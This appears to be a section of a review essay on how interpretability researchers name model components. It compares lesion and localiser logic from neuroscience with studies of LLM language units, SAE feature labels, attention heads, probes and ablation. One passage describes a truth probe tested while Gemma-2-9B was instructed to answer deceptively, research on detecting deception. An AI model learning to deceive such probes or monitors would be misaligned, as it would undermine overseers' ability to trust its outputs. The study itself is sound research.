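
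A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example that patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. If production were simply harder, nobody should lose comprehension alone. But assigning a function to each area on this basis also requires modularity, the assumption that the mind has largely independent parts, so that a lesion removes one and leaves the others intact.

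Artificial networks provided some of the first clear counterexamples. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a small network he had trained to derive the meanings of words from their spelling. Damage to one set of connections impaired its performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones, and damage to another set did the reverse, although neither set was dedicated to either kind of word. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites a substantial literature of such results.

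Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested all the conventional rules for inferring function from a lesion. They simulated damage to a network modelled on the connections between the thalamus and the cortex, and followed how the loss of activity spread. Every rule, including double dissociation, readily led them to assign functions to the wrong structures. A lesion changes the activity of every area that depended on the damaged one, so the resulting behaviour reflects what the rest of the system does without the damaged area.

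Some lesions restore a lost ability. A cat with extensive damage to the visual cortex on one side stops turning towards objects on the opposite side. James Sprague found in 1966 that a second lesion, in the midbrain on the undamaged side, can restore this response. This is probably because the two sides of the midbrain inhibit each other and the first lesion had upset the balance. The usual inference from lesions would instead be that the second area's function is to stop the cat from noticing things. Young and colleagues reproduced paradoxical effects of this kind in models of orienting.

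In a simple network whose connections they knew, they could still use lesion effects to work out which structures contributed to which functions. They considered knowing the connections necessary for this but not sufficient. Interpretability researchers always know the connections, at least in the sense that they can read every weight.

### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

The effect of disabling a brain region can also depend on whether it is silenced temporarily or destroyed. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied the learned courtship song of zebra finches. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which researchers believe generates the song's timing. When Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later, much as before. When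 they instead silenced Nif temporarily with a drug, also in five birds, the songs degraded within minutes and resembled the babbling of young birds. Anyone who had run only the second experiment would probably have concluded that Nif helps to produce the song.

The birds with lesions had not relearned the song, because they had not sung in the meantime. To see what had changed, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. HVC's spontaneous activity immediately dropped sharply, then recovered over the following hours, and by the second day the song was reliably back to normal. HVC can apparently time the song without Nif, but not straight after losing Nif's input. The same pattern appeared in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that this skill survives permanent removal of motor cortex, but disturbing motor cortex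 with a drug or pulses of light disrupted it.

Not every sudden disturbance has this effect. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), brief light stimulation of Nif's connections to HVC left the song intact in four birds. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that the difference between temporary and permanent manipulations did not surprise him. The brain operates on several time scales, and any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

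Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. *Methods matter* describes two areas of the monkey brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Stimulating either one triggers a rapid eye movement. Destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. A researcher who destroyed only one might conclude that it had nothing to do with eye movements.

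Hu and colleagues cite the zebra finches as a warning to interpretability researchers. An ablated language model resembles a bird just after the injection. Its other weights do not adapt over days, though later layers sometimes partly compensate for the loss within the same run. A large effect may therefore mean that the ablated component performs the function, or only that later components cannot handle the unusual input they now receive.

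### Is the face area for faces?

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported that part of the fusiform gyrus responds more to faces than to other things, such as houses. They named it the fusiform face area and took the result as support for a specialised face module. Ishai and colleagues examined the same contrast and concluded that faces and houses engage one distributed recognition process to different degrees. Klein uses the disagreement to show that subtracting the activity in one condition from the activity in another cannot by itself settle such questions. If seeing a face and seeing a house are different tasks, the extra activity for faces points to a separate function. If they are variants of one task, it may only mean that faces require more of the same computation.

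Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and colleagues raised a different objection. Nearly all adults are experts at telling faces apart but few are experts on houses, so a stronger response to faces than to houses could be due to expertise. In 1999 they trained people to recognise individual "Greebles", invented objects that differ subtly in shape, and activity in the face area increased as the trainees became experts. A year later Gauthier and colleagues found a similar increase in bird experts looking at birds and car experts looking at cars.

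Defenders of the name replied that these increases were small compared with the response to faces, that Greebles look rather like faces or bodies, and that experts may just pay closer attention to what they love. Kanwisher, Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nicholas Knouf provided more direct evidence in 2004, when they showed that activity in the area predicts whether people will identify a face, but not whether car experts will identify a car. In the same year Bradley Duchaine and colleagues tested a man with severe lifelong face blindness and found that he learned to recognise Greebles normally. This is hard to explain if faces and Greebles depend on the same expertise mechanism.

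On balance, the evidence favours faces, so "face area" is a well-supported activation claim. Experiments that stimulated or damaged face-selective tissue also support an effect claim. The role claim is less secure because, as Hu and colleagues note, knowing that a region is causally involved in recognising faces does not establish what computation it performs.

### Are "fear circuits" about fear?

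A rat that hears a tone just before each of several electric shocks will later freeze at the tone alone. Damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, prevents this. Joseph LeDoux did much of the work that traced the circuits involved, and he called them fear circuits, as other researchers did. In *Coming to terms with fear* (2014), he argued that the name was a mistake because people take "fear" to mean a conscious feeling, while the experiments measured freezing and bodily reactions. In humans, threatening images shown too briefly to notice can activate the amygdala and set off bodily reactions without any feeling of fear. LeDoux recommended "threat conditioning" for the procedure and "defensive survival circuits" for the circuits. In 2016, he and Daniel Pine also argued that a drug that makes rats freeze less may not make anxious patients feel better.

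Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington defended the old name in 2018. In their view, fear is a brain state that threats cause and that produces freezing, a racing heart and the feeling of being afraid. They thought psychiatry would take a step backwards if it treated reported feelings as the only true measure of fear. Ralph Adolphs likewise defines fear by its causes and effects, so by his definition an animal can be afraid whether or not it has conscious feelings.

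Some of the disagreement is empirical. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues had three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. So the amygdala isn't necessary for every feeling of fear, which counts against treating it as the place where fear arises. But the two camps also disagree about what the word "fear" implies, even though they agree about the freezing rats. Interpretability researchers have the same problem with "deception". They may agree on everything a feature does and still disagree on whether the name fits.

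### A "language network" in language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) made the first broad attempt to use brain localisers on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, the kind of material used with human participants. A "unit" in their study is one number in the vector that a layer passes on, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. For each unit they calculated a t-value, the difference between its average activity on sentences and on non-words, relative to how much its activity varied. They called the units with the highest t-values, up to 1% of the total, the model's language network.

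They then set these units to zero in ten models and tested the models on three sets of language tasks. Removing 0.125% of all units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. Without the top 1% of units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but without a random 1% it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". The selected units also responded more to new sentences than to equations, computer code or random characters.

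This meets the standard for a localiser, and the random control shows that the selected units matter much more than most. But the study has no evidence that the damage is limited to language. People with damage confined to the language network often keep their ability to calculate, reason and understand other minds, which is a major reason for calling it a *language* network. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not see this separation in the models. A model without its language units cannot process the language in its input, so it fails every task given in words. In a university news article by Petersen (2025), however, their co-author Martin Schrimpf suggested that the ablated model could probably still do everything else, though he noted that "we didn't test this".

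Hanna and colleagues argue that the result may have nothing to do with language. Language models contain a few outlier units with values up to 20 times those of other units in the same layer, and even storing these values less precisely severely damages a model's performance. A comparison of activity could easily select these units. Setting them to zero would then ruin the output whatever their function, while a random sample of units would mostly miss them. The objection is plausible, but Hanna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment. It is also weakened by the fact that a t-value takes a unit's variability into account, so large values alone are not enough for selection. A direct test would compare the language units with random units of similar magnitude.

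### Reasoning about numbers and minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localisers. They compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding thought. They also compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. Both contrasts work well in human brains. Only three of the ten models showed the expected specialisation for demanding thought, and four showed it for theory of mind.

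Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the attempt with eleven language models and five models that also process images. As a control, they also removed the units that were *least* active during the localiser task. Removing the localiser's top 1% of units did no more damage, overall, than removing random units or the least active ones, and on a benchmark of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the arithmetic units also affected performance on theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. These localisers do not justify names like "theory-of-mind unit", but the models may still have specialised units that the localisers failed to find.

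### Starting from the task instead

One way to avoid this problem is to select components by their effect on a task. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of a model's performance on each of ten tasks, in five models. Five of the tasks were about linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were about uses of language, such as recalling capital cities. If models had a single network for linguistic form, the circuits for the first five tasks should largely coincide. But the typical overlap between two form circuits was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than the 0.11 between a form circuit and a use circuit. The form tasks did group together when Hanna and colleagues tested how well each circuit performed the other tasks. Whether a model has a "language network" therefore depends partly on whether one measures the circuits'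 overlap or their performance on each other's tasks.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues reached a much more positive result with 46 tasks and six larger models. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical inputs with different right answers, such as "the key" (followed by "is") and "the keys" (followed by "are"). They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the difference and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other input in the pair and measured how much accuracy fell on all the other tasks.

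| Neurons selected on | Average loss on other tasks in the same domain (percentage points) | Average loss on tasks in other domains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

These results are a set of double dissociations, which the earlier localiser studies lacked. Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results, so the choice of ablation does not explain the dissociations. Shared vocabulary probably does not explain them either. GPT-2 represents the meanings of the words but cannot do the reasoning tasks, and it showed only a broad split between language and everything else.

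The labels "language" and "modular" still need care. A model that had lost its "language" neurons could read and answer questions about people and physical objects almost as well as before, but it made mistakes in grammar, so these neurons seem to handle choices of grammatical form. AlKhamissi and colleagues also describe their units as language units, but a model without them could not understand a sentence at all, so they must be doing something different or something more. The domains are also less unified than "modular" suggests, since the top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

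### How the choice of method affects the name

Wu and colleagues tested how much such findings depend on the way researchers select units. In 17 models, they looked for neurons tuned to numbers. When they ranked neurons by how closely their activity followed a straight line, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number. When they allowed curves, they also found, in every model, neurons that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range, like the number neurons known from animal brains. They also ablated neurons selective for particular languages. They found language-specific structure, but the asymmetry between the languages reversed when they ranked the neurons by a different method.

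Removing a set of parameters can have a selective effect that is still broader than their name suggests. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses ablated models to predict the brain activity of people listening to or reading their own language. Removing "English-specific" or "French-specific" parameters worsened the predictions for both English and French participants, and did so less for Chinese participants.

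Similarity to the brain cannot replace these tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues had found that their language units predict human brain activity better than random units do, and counted this in the units' favour. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether brain-like attention heads are also important to a model's answers, using a task in which people and models complete sequences like AAABAAA with B. Across 17 models, the similarity between a head's output and human brain recordings was almost unrelated to the head's estimated effect on the answer. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered accuracy by at most 13 percentage points more than removing random heads, compared with 43 points for the heads selected by their effect. Pinier and colleagues named one group of brain-like heads "novelty heads" because they attend to the symbol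 that stands out, but noted that the name describes where the heads attend, not an established function. Removing heads with this attention pattern did less damage, on average, than removing random heads.

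## Names drawn from observation: activating examples, attention patterns and probes

Pinier and colleagues named their "novelty heads" for where the heads attend, and made clear that the name described only that. Many names in interpretability rest on the same kind of evidence but lack this caveat. Researchers run a model, record its internal activity and look for patterns, without intervening. They may read the texts that most activate a component, look at where an attention head attends, or train a probe to read some property from the activations. These methods are practical to apply to almost every part of a model, but each can lead researchers to give a component a plausible name that is wrong.

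### Labels from activating text

Labels for neurons and SAE features usually come from the text fragments that activate them most. A second model often grades a label by using it to predict the component's activity. Bills and colleagues score the label by the correlation between the predicted and true activations on each token. Other researchers use a simpler test, in which the second model only has to separate texts that activate the component from texts that do not.

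Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the second model's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the label. The labels also tend to be too broad, and a different prompt can produce a different label. Another weakness of a correlation is that it depends mostly on the strongest activations. Suppose that, out of 100,000 tokens, a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens about coffee and an activation of 1 on 2,000 tokens about various other things. A second model that is given only the label "coffee" and predicts the coffee tokens perfectly gets a score of 0.91. But the label covers fewer than 5% of the tokens on which the feature is active and only a third of its total activation.

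The choice of text also affects what a neuron appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied individual neurons of BERT, an early transformer from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple theme, but when the researchers took sentences from a different collection of texts, the same neuron could appear to have a different theme. The neuron was encoding something more complicated than either theme. The same thing happened with directions that combine many neurons. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any common corpus covers. Some sentences in any corpus will activate a neuron most, and if those sentences resemble each other, they will look like a concept.

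Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the meanings that a neuron mixes together, and sometimes they do. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested labelled features of Llama 3.1 8B by hand. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A feature in a later layer had nearly the same label, "references to coffee", but was active on the token "coff", in "coffin" as well as in "coffee". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket". This feature's trigger and effect are consistent, and only its label is wrong. Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on the exposure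 of a photograph.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and did not measure how common such errors are. But the errors are easy to explain, since people write about coffee much more often than about coffins, and the top of the list will therefore probably contain only coffee. Ronge and colleagues also quote Bricken and colleagues, who did some of the first work on sparse autoencoders for language models, as admitting that unrelated meanings "may be hiding in low activations".

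### "Reasoning" features and the word "wait"

An abstract label such as "reasoning" is harder to check than "coffee". To find features for reasoning, researchers usually compare a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with its activations on other text, and select the features that differ most. This is subtraction again, and it has the usual weakness, because step-by-step solutions also contain a lot of "wait", "but" and "let us", and the selected features may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

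Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features selected this way across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. The average difference in the main experiments was 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. They then found the words that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into web text, for example as three single tokens or one three-token phrase. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

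The range includes features that rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations. With a threshold of 0.8, the range falls to 23–66% in the main experiments. One could also reply that a real reasoning feature might respond to "wait", because the word is evidence that someone is reasoning.

Ma and colleagues addressed that reply by testing 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, guess what each feature detects and then write text that fits the guess but contains no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay, the biggest issue". Gemini also paraphrased reasoning texts, keeping their content but changing their style. A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against it if the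 activation fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature.

This is strong evidence against treating the features' names as role claims, and the names look poor even as activation claims. It is less clear whether the result is specific to reasoning. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind, and a search that persistent might defeat many labels that nobody disputes. Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the same way would be a useful comparison. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, in which case the name would not fit any single feature.

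They offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that the activation vector on a reasoning text is

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. If g spreads evenly over *n* other directions, its part in each of them has a typical size of b/√n. Even an autoencoder that already has exactly the right directions will set to zero any part smaller than half its sparsity penalty, and shrink the rest by that amount. Let a and b both be 10 and the penalty 2, so that the cutoff is 1. With 25 directions the typical part is 2, and most parts survive. With 400 directions it is 0.5, and about 95% of the parts disappear, while the cue keeps nine-tenths of its size. In total the reasoning was as large as the cue, but the autoencoder's features now show little except the cue. The model is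 idealised, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their tests, not as a description of how real autoencoders learn.

They also amplified the three top-ranked features of one model and called the changes in the model's test scores minimal or negative. For one feature the drop was large, from 37.9% to 13.6% accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. The feature clearly affects the output, but a large disturbance can lower accuracy whatever the feature's function.

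### Labels and the effects of steering

Researchers often check a label by steering. If amplifying the "coffee" feature makes the model talk about coffee, they accept the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, object that this usually means trying one feature at one strength. They tried a range of strengths on a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose top activating examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a moderate strength it began to talk like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength it gave no disclaimers, although amplifying the feature should have kept the rate high if the label was right.

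Only a minority of the philosopher's answers were fully coherent, although a similar switch in Google's Gemma-2-2B, from disclaimers to a collective "we", left the text coherent. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, they found no further coherent example. Steering strong enough to change Qwen's manner of speaking had already degraded its text, so this result does not show that such switches are rare. The usual automatic checks for coherence look for loops and odd lengths, and they did not flag text with only a third of the normal variety of words, so an experimenter who relied on them could mistake damage for successful steering.

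Scores for finding features have a similar problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a statistical coefficient used to choose features with the measured effect of steering them slightly. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and it had the opposite sign for 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs, depending on the setting. A high score was therefore poor evidence even of which way a feature would push the output. A feature's effect can also depend on the input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect, and proposes comparing a feature's effects across contexts before treating them as one function.

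### Labelling features by what they do

One reply is to label a feature by its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the "business competition" feature by the words it promotes as well as the text that activates it, and Arad and colleagues showed that features chosen by their output scores are better for steering. But few researchers grade labels by the feature's effect on the output. In the survey by Feldhus and Kopf, eleven studies score labels by simulating activations and three by intervening on the model.

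Features can seem useless because their labels are poor. In a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, simple methods steered models better than SAE features did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE features labelled in a different way steer about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, a form of extra training that takes little compute. Part of the earlier failure was therefore due to the labels, which had led experimenters to choose the wrong features.

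A label that predicts the effect of amplifying a feature is enough for someone who wants to steer a model. Someone who wants to monitor the model needs to know when the model itself activates the feature, which amplifying it doesn't show. An experimenter may also amplify a feature far beyond any value it normally takes. The label supports a claim about the feature's effect under those conditions, but it doesn't establish the feature's role in the model.

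### Heads named for where they attend

Attention weights seem to offer a more direct view. They map which words a head attends to from each word, and people find these maps easy to read. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that in 2019 Clark and colleagues found heads that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", or pronouns to the people they refer to. It was natural to infer that the model uses these heads to work out grammar.

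Doubts followed in the same year. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found only a weak relation between how much attention a word gets and how much it matters to the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people, from whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually relies on. The debate had confused the two. A neat attention map is plausible, but finding out whether it is faithful requires an intervention. Even then, the map covers only half of what a head does, because it leaves out the information the head passes on.

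### How the choice of score determines the "visual heads"

Many researchers still find heads by ranking them on an attention score and then name the top of the list. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined this practice in models that read an image together with text. The scores measure how much attention a head pays to the part of the image that a question is about:

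score = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ A(i, j), summed over positions i in Q and image tokens j in T

A(i, j) is the head's attention from position i to position j, T is the relevant part of the image, and Q is the set of positions from which we read the attention. Gandikota and Bau used such a score to find "gaze heads". They asked questions about comic strips, such as "What is happening in the third panel from the left?", and read the attention from the last token of the prompt. Park and colleagues used requests like "Find the truck" to find "visual retrieval heads", and read the attention from the words of the request or from the model's answer.

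Kadir and Sonntag defined twelve scores, one for each combination of two question types, three positions and two image collections. For each score, they kept the top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, about 9% of the total.

| Difference between two searches | Heads in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Collection of images | 84 (median) |
| Type of question | 55 (median) |
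| Position from which attention is read | 49 (median) |

The high agreement between random halves shows that each score is reliable, but changing a detail that few readers would notice replaces half the heads. A researcher who checked only the agreement between halves would miss this.

To find out which heads the model needs, Kadir and Sonntag stopped each set from attending to the image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about photographs. As a control, they did the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, because heads in some layers may matter more regardless of what they attend to. The two sets found with "Find the truck." and the words of the request had by far the clearest effect. Blocking them lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more than it did with unrelated images. The average for 250 random sets was close to zero, and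 the two sets lay 17 to 19 standard deviations above it. Blocking the heads found with the score for gaze heads made no measurable difference. Neither did blocking the 100 heads that attend most to images in general, which counts against naming a "visual head" by the amount of its visual attention.

A further experiment suggests why the position matters. Blocking the best set only at the question and the answer options did as much damage as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only at the last token did none. The model apparently extracts the relevant information from the image as it processes the question, so heads that attend to the image from the last token may add little. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, heads found from the last token mattered as much as the others.

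Gandikota and Bau supported the name "gaze heads" with a steering experiment. They forced the heads to attend to a chosen panel, and the model's answers followed that panel 83.1% of the time. Their control was one random set of heads. When Kadir and Sonntag steered heads towards different photographs in a grid, single random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so one random set is almost useless as a comparison. None of the twelve discovered sets steered reliably better than its random sets. This result is not conclusive, because the experiment used only the very strong steering of the earlier work, and a pilot suggests that several discovered sets do steer better than random sets when the steering is weaker. "Gaze head" is a fair name for where these heads attend from the last token, but that attention does not show that the model relies on them to see.

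### Probes and what the model uses

Researchers name a component after looking at its activating examples or attention maps, but with a probe they start from the name. They choose a property, such as whether a statement is true, collect activation vectors for examples with known answers, and train a small classifier to predict the answer from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction, and if the probe works on new examples, people soon start to call it the "truth direction".

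A probe can succeed without finding the property. For example, most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe trained to identify parts of speech can recognise individual words and memorise the answers. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as assigning random labels to word types. "Dog" might get the label 7 wherever it occurs, and "run" the label 3. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. If a probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the random labels, its success is little evidence that the vectors represent parts of speech. The evidence would be stronger if it got only 60% on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity, which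 is a different quantity from the selectivity of a brain region.

Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is there. The model may never use it. A thermometer on a factory wall can reveal whether the machines are running, but no machine depends on the heat in the wall. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a direct test called amnesic probing. They used a probe to find the directions that carry a property, removed those directions from the activations, and measured how the model's performance changed. For a single direction w of length one, removing it means replacing the vector h with

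h − (w·h)w

which leaves every other direction as it was. They found that a probe's accuracy need not be related to how much the model depends on the property.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, cite later work by Canby and colleagues, who hold that the test requires removing the property completely while sparing unrelated information. If some of the property remains, the model may seem not to need it, and if other information is removed too, the model may fail for an unrelated reason.

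Good probes can also be useless for finding where a model does something. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example from Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text. A probe that read all 4,096 numbers of the vector succeeded fully at every layer, so it didn't show where to intervene, even though interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to a single direction narrowed the search only to the first sixteen layers.

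Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model simple factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

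Tiwari and colleagues next removed features from the activations and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the features on both lists was bound to change more answers, since they were chosen partly because the answer is sensitive to them. The small effect of removing the features most aligned with the probe is more informative. Those features were active, since removing them shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the features on both lists.

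Even the features that change the answer do not clearly deserve the name "truth". Across 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed the answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only four times, and the model did not become more accurate. Removing features that favour the word "True" would produce the same result. Tiwari and colleagues interpret it as the loss of evidence for "True", which is possible, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

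### Features that depend on the autoencoder

All this assumes a definite component to name. Neurons and attention heads exist in the model whether or not anyone studies them, but SAE features come from a second network that researchers train, and the researchers choose how many features it has. Some had hoped that an autoencoder with enough features would find the model's true concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the features are complete (none is missing) and atomic (none is made of simpler ones).

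To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder then rebuilds the model's activations more accurately, the new feature carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it rebuilds them less accurately, it now represents the same thing twice. They used eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest autoencoder made larger errors on text that activated it.

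Larger autoencoders therefore learn features that smaller ones miss, but they also change the features that the smaller ones had. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two active features. A larger one can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with one. Training favours having few active features, so it favours a "blue square" feature even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

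They looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But together the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may also contain something that the list leaves out.

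Chance also affects which features appear. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The rest may still describe real patterns, since there can be many good ways to divide up the same activations. But a researcher who reports an "Einstein feature" has named a part of one autoencoder, and a colleague who trains another on the same model may instead find separate features for scientists, Germans and celebrities.

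## What removing a component shows

A model may contain information that it never uses, so researchers often ablate a component, which means removing its contribution and measuring how the output changes. If GPT-2 can no longer complete sentences about Mary and John without a certain head, it needed that head. But the drop in performance is weaker evidence of what the head does than many component names imply.

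### What goes in the component's place

Later layers still read the residual stream after an ablation, so researchers have to put something where the component's output was. They have four common choices:

- *Zero ablation* puts in zeros.
- *Mean ablation* puts in the component's average output over a set of texts.
- *Resample ablation* puts in its output on another text, chosen at random.
- *Counterfactual ablation* puts in its output on a matched text without the relevant information, such as Wang and colleagues' partner sentences with three unrelated names.

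The choice of replacement matters because the replacement can itself harm the network's performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes what the component conveyed about the input, from spoofing, which inserts something false or incoherent. Disconnecting a car's fuel gauge can amount to spoofing. If the needle drops to empty, the driver will stop for petrol even though the tank is full.

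To separate the effects of deletion and spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. No constant carries information about the input, so every constant deletes that information completely, and any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the best constant for the median component did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from spoofing.

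The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. The correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as "too aggressive", because a pared-down model needed more components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros. The size of a published circuit therefore depends partly on what replaces the removed components.

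A drop in performance shows only that the component mattered on the inputs tested and with the replacement used. Researchers often shorten this to "the component is necessary for the task", which leaves out both conditions.

### Needed for everything

A component can be necessary for a task because it is necessary for nearly every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science exam questions. They estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block, took the top tenth for each example, and kept the components that recurred in at least half of the examples. For five of the six tasks, zeroing these components did clearly more damage than zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up.

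Li and Subramani also zeroed the circuits of the other tasks, a test that many studies would have skipped before naming the components after the task. Accuracy on a task fell almost as much when they zeroed another task's circuit as when they zeroed its own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one way of estimating importance and 5.4 with another. A random control cannot reveal this problem, because most randomly chosen components are not the ones that every task needs.

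Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, which fits the dissociations that Han and colleagues found with neurons. But the neurons that recurred across examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, so a name for them would leave out most of what the method found on each example.

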